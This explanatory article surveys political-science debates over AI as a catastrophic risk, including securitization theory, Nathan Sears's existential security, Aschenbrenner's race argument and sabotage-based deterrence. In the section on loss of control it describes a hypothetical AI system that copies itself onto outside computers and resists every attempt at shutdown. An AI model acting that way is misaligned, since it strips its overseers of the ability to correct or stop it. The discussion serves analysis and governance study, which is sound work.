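# Artificial intelligence as a catastrophic risk in political science: loss of control and the politics of the argument

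## What political scientists mean by AI as a catastrophic risk

Political scientists, especially those who study international relations (how states deal with one another), disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a catastrophic risk, one that could harm people on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also disagree about what follows politically when influential people say that it is. Risk researchers and security scholars both use the word "existential" in this debate but mean different things by it. Risk researchers ask how bad an event would be and how likely it is, while security scholars ask how a society comes to treat something as a threat.

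### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and in 2008 he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković popularized "global catastrophic risk" with an edited book. A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously damages human wellbeing worldwide. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, call this the most widely cited definition and "perhaps vaguest". It leaves open how much damage counts as serious. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a rough threshold of several million deaths or severe worldwide disruption of the social and political order.

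Most global catastrophes would not be existential. A new virus that killed one person in ten would kill some 800 million people, more than died in all the wars of the twentieth century, but the survivors could rebuild, as Europeans did after the Black Death. Jehn and colleagues give a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example of an existential catastrophe. Such a dictatorship might come about with few deaths, but if nobody could ever overthrow it, it would close off nearly everything that people might otherwise have done. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, and the dictatorship fits that scheme only because Chin's threshold for catastrophe covers political disruption as well as deaths.

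Most of the AI papers that Jehn and colleagues reviewed use the term "existential risk", and most concentrate on extinction without explaining how it differs from lesser disasters. A political scientist who finds extinction far-fetched may therefore dismiss the literature as a whole, including milder claims they would find reasonable. Some climate researchers use "existential risk" more broadly, for threats to the survival of an individual, a community or a nation state. Under one much simpler scheme, warming above 3 °C is catastrophic and warming above 5 °C is beyond catastrophic.

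### Losing control, suddenly or by degrees

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain or correct general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task. Chin distinguishes it from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to cause harm intentionally. In Chin's model of a biological attack, a malicious person uses an AI model with dual-use knowledge of biology to develop a weapon, then releases it, and many people die. The attack depends on a malicious person, but loss of control can happen without one because the harm comes from what the system does or from what people have let it take over.

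Control could be lost suddenly, at an identifiable time, or gradually. In a sudden loss, a system might, for instance, copy itself onto computers that its developer does not run and resist every attempt to shut it down, so that within days the people responsible discover they cannot stop it. In a gradual loss, companies, ministries and armies hand over one task after another because the machine is faster and cheaper, and the staff who knew how to do the work retire or move on. Eventually nobody is able to take the decisions back, although each step looked sensible to whoever took it. Some writers make much the same distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk.

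According to Chin, frontier AI companies typically test their models for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is not on that list, and a test of a single model probably could not detect it, because it is a condition of institutions. It is also the version closest to what political scientists already study, which is who holds power and whether anyone can correct them.

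These categories overlap. A person could release a system on purpose and then lose control of it, and Chin allows for a wide spectrum between harm from humans and harm from AI. Present-day systems may also make older dangers worse. In a paper included in the review by Jehn and colleagues, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue that current AI poses no existential risk in itself but can add to the risk of nuclear war by weakening cybersecurity and increasing political tension. Dafoe (2022) attributes the danger partly to states, arguing that security competition between great powers can create extreme and even existential risks and is among the hardest things to govern.

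Scholars still disagree about how plausible any of this is. Chin, who takes the danger seriously, concedes that people who warn of extinction have mostly argued vaguely and from first principles, and have given few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems would lead to it.

### Securitization

Securitization is the political process by which an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures. The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Its standard statement is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998).

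Securitization begins when an actor, usually someone whose office or expertise gives their words weight, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object. This is the theory's name for whatever the actor says is in danger and needs protection, such as a nation or humanity. The actor typically claims that unless we deal with this threat first, nothing else will matter. An audience, such as a parliament, the voters or a group of allied governments, then has to respond. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, explains that the process is complete when the audience accepts the claim and supports extraordinary measures. If the audience refuses, the attempt has failed and remains only a "securitizing move". Extraordinary measures are those that ordinary politics would not permit, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of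 normal legal procedure.

For example, a government might want to remove a foreign company's equipment from the country's telephone network. Its ministers (the actor) would tell parliament (the audience) that the equipment would let a hostile power cripple the nation (the referent object) in a crisis. If parliament agreed, the government could ban the company without the hearings and evidence that a normal trade case would require. Otherwise, the matter would stay with the telecoms regulator.

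Real cases seldom fit securitization theory neatly. Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions in the theory and argued that its central ideas were often too vague. Other critics see securitization as slow social construction, with no single decisive speech. This second criticism fits AI rather well, since it is hard to name the day on which any audience accepted or rejected the warnings.

A scholar can trace all these steps without deciding whether the threat is real, since they could be the same for an approaching asteroid and an imaginary conspiracy. Risk researchers use "existential" to describe an outcome for humanity, whose probability can be debated, while securitization theorists use it to describe a kind of claim, which a speaker can make on behalf of a nation, a religion or a currency. Because emergency treatment cuts debate short, the Copenhagen scholars generally prefer desecuritization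 in the long run, which means returning an issue to ordinary bargaining. Some climate researchers have a related concern about response risk, the harm that measures to prevent a catastrophe could cause. Jehn and colleagues cite Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, who fear that governments could invoke climate security to justify emergency powers and crackdowns on protesters and migrants.

The 1998 framework dealt mainly with states and similar groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that such groups easily cast each other as threats, whereas anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But they thought the school had neglected what happens above the state, and they proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization in which humanity or a civilization is the referent object. National securitization, by contrast,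 frames an issue as a threat to one's own state, usually from a rival. The standard example of macrosecuritization is the Cold War, because for four decades governments on every continent fitted their local quarrels into one struggle. The political scientist Nathan Sears later used the concept to ask why great powers so often fail to act together on threats to humankind.

### The sentence that made the list

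In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a twenty-two-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that experts had declared AI a threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" and that the world must take them seriously. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, reprints his words among other officials' statements.

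In the Copenhagen School's terms, the statement was an incomplete macrosecuritizing move. It had actors with authority, an existential threat and humanity as the referent object, but it called for no specific measures, extraordinary or otherwise. That omission made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. Scientists had warned the world about their own work before, most famously after 1945, and Jehn and colleagues trace catastrophic-risk research partly to the atomic scientists' warnings and the antinuclear protests that followed. In 2023, however, several signatories ran the companies building the technology, and critics quickly asked what those companies stood to gain.

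Political scientists argue about the grouping of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The three risks are not much alike. States own nuclear weapons, and the effects of a warhead on a city are well known. Pandemics have happened many times, so epidemiologists have records to work from. There is no record of AI causing an extinction, and private companies develop most of the leading systems. The sentence also compares risks of different scales. It sets extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, most of which would be catastrophic but not existential.

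Whether AI belongs on a list with nuclear war and pandemics matters because governments already have institutions for those two risks. If it does, arms control treaties, inspections and disease surveillance become natural models for governing AI, and so perhaps do the emergency powers that come with them. Someone who rejects the list may think that extinction is too unlikely, that AI doesn't spread the way the comparison implies, or that the signatories were acting in their own interest. A person can hold any one of these objections without the others.

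### Where the discipline stands

Research on catastrophic risk has grown quickly, and AI is its largest topic. In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched the bibliographic database OpenAlex for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by how many references they shared, discarded those that were unconnected or off-topic, and kept 1,105 in ten clusters. Output rose from around ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Climate change had almost as many papers as AI. Pandemics and governance each had a cluster, though governance's share of the research has fallen steadily since the field's early years.

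Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it is the danger people most often compare with AI. Much of the reason is probably that the search caught only documents containing one of the two phrases, and security scholars have written about nuclear war for decades without needing either. So the count measures a fairly small, self-described field. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60 percent of its publications, and many of the most prolific authors work at a few specialized institutes. The review, several of whose authors belong to such institutes, recommends closer ties with neighboring disciplines and with policy.

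Political science came late to the subject. Farrell (2026), in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?*, writes that his colleagues have had "remarkably little to say" about AI. He suspects that the technical complexity put them off, as did the endless argument over whether machines will surpass individual human minds. He would rather they compared AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which condense vast amounts of information so that large societies can coordinate. *AI as Social Technology*, which he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If they are right, the usual account of a sudden loss of control is based on a mistake, but their objection does not apply to a gradual loss, which requires no such agent.

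The American Political Science Association (APSA), also trying to catch up, created a presidential task force in the fall of 2025 under Taeku Lee, Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker (APSA 2026). The result is a twelve-chapter volume, Persily and Tucker's *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026). The subject was moving so fast that the editors released drafts in May 2026, ahead of the printed book due in January 2027 (Stanford Law School, *How Will AI Reshape Politics?*, 2026). More than 60 scholars contributed, so the volume is about as good a guide to the discipline's priorities as one can get.

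Catastrophic risk is not prominent among them. The abstract of the volume's *Introduction* (2026) lists topics including democracy, public administration, national security, the labor market and public opinion, along with the concerns that recur across chapters: the power of a few AI corporations, opaque and unrepeatable model outputs, bias, and the lack of agreed benchmarks. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The chapter most likely to cover them is *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026), but its abstract is about rivalry between the United States and China, semiconductors, export controls and the battlefield. It also notes that AI capability is hard to measure or verify, and that governance is therefore moving away from the models of traditional arms control, which bears directly on the nuclear comparison. The abstract of *AI and Political Theory* (2026) mentions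 the possibility that AI systems might have rights, but not loss of control.

Abstracts are a coarse measure, since a chapter can discuss at length something its abstract omits, but they show what the contributors put first. That emphasis fits the argument that APSA (2027) presents as central to the book, which is that regulation, institutions and political choices shape AI's effects along with technical capability. The association has also given some attention to graver risks. Political Science Now's *International Politics of AI* (2025) invited scholars to a research group on transformative technologies, arms races and wars for the association's 2025 virtual meeting.

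Scholars who write about AI as a catastrophic risk take roughly four positions. Some hold that advanced AI threatens all of humanity and that states should work together to counter the threat. Others see AI mainly as a contest between states, in which the main danger is a rival's lead or a war over it. A third group regards AI as a powerful but manageable technology that requires ordinary regulation and societies that can withstand the disruption it causes. A fourth group studies the warnings themselves as a use of power by the people who issue them.

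## The view that AI threatens humanity as a whole

The central argument for regarding AI as a threat to humanity as a whole is that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, the country that built it would probably be no safer than any other. Governments choose where to aim a missile, but they could not choose whom an uncontrolled system harms. A state can win a war, and it may benefit for years from having better technology, but winning a race to build an uncontrollable system would not help it, because its own citizens would suffer along with everyone else's.

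Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, probably did more than anyone to develop this idea into a theory of international relations. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). Five months later he died in a fire in Montreal, aged 35, before he could turn it into a book. He wrote about nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases as well as AI, and much of his argument does not depend on any forecast about AI.

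### Why national defense might protect nobody

*Existential security* (Sears, 2020) starts from the claim that people have acquired the means to destroy themselves. It uses the term "anthropogenic existential threats" for threats that come from human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. This is broader than the usual definition of existential risk, since a collapsed civilization might recover. The difference matters for AI because someone who doubts that machines could kill everyone may still think that losing control of the systems that run power, payments and food supplies could bring a civilization down.

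If such threats exist, each people's survival depends on how the others behave, a condition that Sears calls survival interdependence. Nuclear winter is the clearest example. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail, and people would starve even in countries that had taken no part in the war. Those countries' defense ministries could not prevent the famine. An AI system that spread across the world's computers would create the same kind of dependence, because one laboratory's carelessness would endanger people in other countries.

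Sears then argues that the usual ways of keeping a country safe no longer fit the danger. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* sets out his theory of historical security materialism, which holds that the "forces of destruction" available in a given period determine which "modes of protection" can work and which political units can keep their people safe. For example, walls protected towns for centuries, but once artillery could knock them down, a town could hardly defend itself alone. Sears thinks nation-states are now in much the same position.

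The practices he thinks have stopped working include war itself and the balance of power, in which states arm or form alliances so that none can dominate. He says the same of self-help, the doctrine that each state must look after itself because no authority stands above it. All of these assume that the danger comes from another government, which can be beaten or frightened off. Two nuclear powers may deter each other by building up their arsenals, but an accident or a misjudgment could then set off more warheads. Deterrence would be even less useful against AI. If engineers cannot correct their own system, a rival who responds with a more capable one only adds another system that somebody may lose control of.

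Sears concludes that in an age when people can destroy themselves, "security" is better understood as the survival of humanity. His argument depends on that premise, and it is much stronger for nuclear war than for AI. We know what warheads do to cities, and climate models give some idea of what the smoke would do to crops. For AI, the premise depends on loss of control being a real possibility, which many political scientists do not accept.

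Someone can accept every premise without concluding that national security is obsolete. A government that expected its own people to die with everyone else would have a selfish reason to cooperate. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and holds that the framework will succeed only if states see it as serving their own national security. But self-interest also gives each state a reason to want its rivals to hold back first while it keeps its own options open.

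### Existential security

Sears proposes existential security as an alternative. In this policy framework, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, is humankind. He finds serious limitations in both national security, which protects states, and human security, which protects individual people. He also warns that the national frame could make existential threats worse. He wants states and global institutions to rely on mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan across generations. Officials would therefore have to consider how a policy affects people not yet born, in any country, and could not count a rival's loss as a gain.

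Sears took the structure of the framework from the Copenhagen School, whose members mostly used it to describe what politicians do and were wary of the results, but he recommended it. Hobson and Corry (2023), whose reply to him is also called *Existential security*, credit him with the first explicit account of security in existential-risk research. However, they doubt that a logic made for sovereign states can be extended to the planet without extending emergency rule too. Belfield (2023), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, writes in the memorial article *Nathan Sears* that when Sears presented the idea there in May 2020, it started a long debate on the same point.

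Governments would have to do a great deal to achieve existential security. For nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones thinks it probably means abolition, and he would replace the American-led international order with "common security", in which states seek safety together with their likely adversaries. For AI, *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay applying Sears's work to the debate about superintelligence, mentions a moratorium or a single international project. Either would require governments to give up some control over what their own companies and armies may build.

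AI policy may not need to treat AI as a threat to humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that managing risks through conventional policymaking gives more sustainable and cooperative results than identifying threats. *Against Aschenbrenner* partly agrees, since companies and regulators can adopt technical standards and safety tests without declaring an emergency. But it argues that treating AI as a threat to humanity would probably be safer in the long term, if that approach succeeded.

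### Why the great powers fail to act together

In his dissertation, Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humankind. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard says that an issue threatens humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states don't do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

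Sears's test is tougher than the Copenhagen School's because the measures must be sufficient as well as accepted. To apply it, a scholar must judge how large the danger really is, which the Copenhagen School carefully avoids. Someone who thinks AI poses no existential threat can agree with Sears that governments ignored the warnings without seeing that as a failure.

Sears compared ten attempts to warn the world. They include campaigns over the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons, global warming and biodiversity loss, as well as several over nuclear weapons and one over AI. Some at least partly succeeded, notably those on the ozone hole and nuclear proliferation. He studied three cases at length: the failure to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

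In each failure, Sears found two rival stories about the same technology. In one, which he calls humanity securitization, the threat is the technology itself, and the remedy is restraint by everyone, including limits on what sovereign states may do. In the other, national securitization, the threat is a foreign power that might get the technology first, and the remedy is to stay ahead. The two are hard to combine because they call for opposite policies. A government that believes its survival depends on having the strongest AI will see a pause as a danger in itself. *Against Aschenbrenner* points out that such a government may race even when it has no serious competitor.

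The essay's target, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is a good example of the national story. Aschenbrenner uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. He uses "existential" seven times, but only once clearly to mean the danger that AI poses to humankind, and three of the other uses refer to a race with China. Word counts are a crude measure, but these fit his outright statement that the United States must win.

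Sears explains which story prevails by three variables:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** When the ranking of the great powers is settled, each can afford some restraint. When one is rising fast, the others worry that any restraint will cost them their place.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists, generals, companies and officials all compete to persuade the people who decide for the state. Physicists argued for international control of the atom in the 1940s, and advocates of national advantage outmaneuvered them.
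- **The beliefs of political leaders.** Two presidents with the same briefing may fear different things, one the weapon and the other the enemy who might build it.

Suppose that scientists in two leading powers warn their governments that the next generation of AI may be impossible to control. The two countries might agree to stop if neither expects to overtake the other, the scientists have easy access to their leaders, and both leaders find the warning credible. But if one country is catching up quickly and its rival's generals control the briefings, the same warning about the same technology could lead each government to speed up, hoping to reach the dangerous technology first and handle it better. According to Sears, cooperation fails when governments fear each other more than they fear the threat itself.

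The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Ten cases are few for a theory with three variables, and much depends on how Sears classified them. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union secretly broke it. He also suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of great power cooperation. Another problem is that one of the variables, leaders' beliefs, is very similar to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Saying that leaders failed to act on a threat because they were more afraid of something else comes close to describing the failure again.

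Other scholars put less weight on rivalry. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, examine nuclear weapons and climate change and find that policymakers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" such threats. The word suggests that officials come to see them as a normal, permanent condition. If so, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not be enough, since governments can ignore a permanent danger even when they are not rivals.

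### How a dangerous technology becomes hard to give up

Rivalry also cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons survived the end of the Cold War. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to examine how a technology that endangers everybody is adopted and then persists, and offers an explanation that involves timing.

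When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some for world government. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons, which made them hard to give up. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. A society can change course most easily while a technology is young, but that is also when it knows least about what the technology will do. By the time it knows, institutions and interests have formed around the technology and made it hard to abandon, a condition called technological lock-in.

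According to the article, the same may happen with climate engineering and possibly with AI. Hospitals that adopt AI systems for diagnosis, for instance, might train fewer specialists. If someone showed convincingly ten years later that such systems could escape control, the government could not switch them off without closing hospitals. This closely resembles the gradual form of loss of control. AI may be harder to give up than nuclear weapons were, because ordinary people use it in their work.

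The other half of the argument concerns rare disasters. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts them with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it. Communities sometimes solve that problem by learning from experience, as when fishermen see their catch shrink and agree on quotas. People can't learn from rare catastrophes in this way until it is too late, so they misjudge and neglect the risk.

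Nuclear deterrence fits this pattern because many people believe it makes major wars less frequent but far worse when deterrence fails. Spraying sulfates into the upper atmosphere would involve a similar trade-off. It would cool the planet, and governments might feel able to go on burning fuel, but temperatures could soar if a later disaster interrupted the spraying. In both cases, a society trades a serious and fairly common problem for a rarer and much larger one. An AI system that prevented thousands of ordinary deaths every year but carried a small chance of catastrophe would tempt voters in the same way.

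### A small chance, every year

If such a bargain carries a chance *p* of catastrophe in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that *p* stays the same and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 percent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 63 percent over a century and about 95 percent over three. But over a president's four-year term it is only about 4 percent, so a president who does nothing will very probably leave office before a catastrophe happens.

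In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At one in a million, the chance over a century would be only about 0.01 percent. He admits that this is a ballpark estimate, since there have not been enough nuclear wars to calculate a rate. For AI, there is not even a ballpark estimate that most experts would accept.

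Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the people who have it now enjoy the benefits, while much of the expected harm falls on people who come later. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* he had already argued that, if deterrence works as its defenders say, it exploits those later generations. Each generation can calculate that the gamble is worth taking and pass the weapons on, until war comes.

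Survey evidence suggests that people can think a catastrophe is likely and still do little about it. In one study from the 1980s that Rendall cites, 44 percent of students at the University of New Hampshire put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at even or higher, but only 12 percent reported being involved in issues directly connected with the nuclear arms race. When other researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important danger, they most often said it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Rendall adds that people tend to set aside problems they see no way to solve. If that holds for AI, warnings without a workable remedy may have little effect even on people who believe them.

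Rendall raises an obvious objection to this argument. If anything with a fixed yearly chance eventually happens, the argument implies that no policy can save us. But the chance need not stay fixed. If it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 18 percent. The case for urgency therefore depends on whether governments can keep reducing the risk, and Rendall thinks they are not trying very hard.

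### Whether the danger from AI would ever end

Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and transition risks. A state risk, such as living with nuclear arsenals, lasts as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, and the total risk grows with every year they spend in it. A transition risk comes from passing through a dangerous change, much like crossing a minefield, and ends once people are safely through.

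Many researchers treat superintelligent AI as a transition risk. They think the hard part is to align the first such system, meaning to make it reliably pursue what people want. After that, humanity should be out of danger, perhaps with the system's help. The lock-in article gives two reasons to doubt this. First, alignment may not be a single problem with a single solution. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung have argued that it could be messy and extended, and the article compares it to curing all disease instead of curing polio. Second, even if engineers solved alignment, it might not stay solved. This worry seems reasonable, since companies keep training new systems, and a method that works on this year's model may fail on the next.

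If these doubts are right, the yearly arithmetic and the temptation to put things off could apply to AI after all. The author borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. One more step always looks like a fairly good bet, particularly to a company that cares little about the distant future. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than most researchers, but the analogy holds even if the chance of disaster at each rung is small.

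The distinction also affects what governments should do. To get through a transition, they might accept a pause or emergency controls for a few years and then lift them. A state risk has no end date, so extraordinary measures against it would have to become permanent, which is what critics of securitization fear, or be replaced by ordinary institutions that can monitor the risk for generations. Sears's intergenerational timeframe fits the second option better than the language of emergency does. A sense of emergency also fades. Rendall notes that people in the first decades after Hiroshima widely understood how extraordinary their situation was, and that it has since come to seem normal.

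### Who can speak for humanity

A serious objection to any theory that takes humankind as its referent object (the thing to be protected) is that humanity has no parliament, army or treasury. A minister who warns of a threat to the nation can go to parliament, but when scientists sign a statement on behalf of the species, nobody has the job of answering it.

Sears argues that macrosecuritization succeeds when the great powers agree, because with no world authority to speak or act for humanity, these states are both the main speakers and the main audience. In a separate paper, he redefined "great power" to fit this argument, assessing eight leading states by whether their national capabilities posed an existential threat to humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified. This definition bases both a state's rank and its share of the responsibility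 on the harm it could do to everyone.

This is realistic about power, but it applies less well to AI than to warheads. Companies build most of the leading AI systems, and they are neither great powers nor representatives of humanity. A government can regulate these companies, but it must first know what they are building.

Sears himself had doubts about the word "humanity". In September 2020 he told Belfield about an article that criticized apocalyptic thinking as largely white, and said his own bibliographies were full of "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitted he had played down differences between communities that might fear different things. A farmer in a country with no AI industry might reasonably object to the American, Russian and Chinese governments deciding which dangers count.

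The theory also has an internal difficulty, because it relies for humankind's safety on the three governments with perhaps the most reason to fear one another. By Sears's own account, they fail when that fear prevails. Lewis-Jones wants each of them to treat human survival as part of its national security, which may be the only framing that defense ministries take seriously. But an official who thinks about AI in those terms could easily decide that it is safest to build it before anyone else does.

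## The view that AI is first a contest between states

Many strategists accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic but doubt that humanity can respond to it together. They think any plan for AI has to work among states that distrust one another. Aschenbrenner first set out this position in full in *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024 after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, alongside the 165-page essay he launched a fund that invests in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. He therefore stood to profit if investors believed his forecasts, though that doesn't show whether his argument is sound.

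### Why a lead might matter so much

The essay's chapter on strategy, *The free world must prevail*, begins with military power. Superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. Aschenbrenner thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the advantage this would bring to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find hidden submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable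 missiles on the ground.

A milder version of this worry does not require superintelligence. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines had gone on its first deployment. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, coming second in an AI race would be much less frightening.

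Aschenbrenner next argues that China will compete. He conceded in 2024 that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American laboratories. But he argued that China could make adequate chips and had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it lacked, including the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He was forecasting what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI.

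Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because a signatory could break out of it too quickly. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. If neither side had any warheads, the first few would matter enormously. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would resemble this case. Inspectors might catch a secret project and still be too late, if a few months' lead were enough to win.

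He uses these premises to argue for racing on grounds of safety. A country two months ahead has too small a lead to stop and check its systems, but a country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical point or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept American safety rules and limits on who could have the technology.

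In the later chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily. He doesn't trust competing companies to slow down together, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command what amounts to a weapon. But he also describes how hard it would be for a government to use its lead. In his scenario, officials see ambiguous signs that the next system may be unsafe and consider waiting three months, then hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A lead gives officials room to be cautious, but they may not use it after years of hearing that every month counts.

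### Loss of control as one danger among several

Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously and expects "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly build better AI systems. But judging by history, he thinks AGI's greatest existential risk is that it will give people new means of mass killing, such as engineered diseases that terrorists could afford. He treats controlling AI as a very hard technical problem that a secure government would have more time to solve.

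The danger is even less prominent in Mahmood (2026), *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Donald Trump. Mahmood wants the government to understand AI, lead in it, deny it to adversaries and prepare for new threats. He gives one sentence to the possibility of "large-scale malfunction", in a passage on how unpredictable the technology is. He also wants tools to track and possibly disable dangerous foreign projects, and he would require adversaries to prove by technical means that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. This last demand fits poorly with a strategy of competition that assumes promises are worthless, because if such proof is possible, the United States and China could presumably each provide it to the other.

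Other strategists argue that a country needs safety to compete. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) measures the value of AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. This gives even a very competitive government a reason to invest in safety. But the argument works best for accidents that a country can survive and learn from, because after a permanent loss of control nobody would be able to weigh the losses against the benefits.

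Chorev and Predd (2025), also at RAND, argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that Washington should plan for the worst. They point out that national security officials rarely choose their crises. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's global commitments before the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare for a crisis this decade, including by considering measures that now seem infeasible.

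A person who thinks AGI unlikely could accept that advice, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn. But it doesn't settle which worst case to prepare for. Preparing for China to develop AGI first calls for speed, while preparing for AGI that nobody can control calls for delay. Chorev and Predd want to both reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", but these aims may conflict just when the choice between them matters.

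### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's lead could try to stop the rival instead of outrunning it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

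*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in Time, considers how the United States might respond if China pulled ahead and was about to let its AI systems improve themselves. Washington would have reason to interfere, because China could dominate the United States if it kept control of the resulting AI, and Americans would be in danger if it lost control. The United States could begin by secretly corrupting the system's training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and attack the data centers as a last resort. Beijing might hold back if it expected this, and the threat of similar Chinese attacks would restrain Washington.

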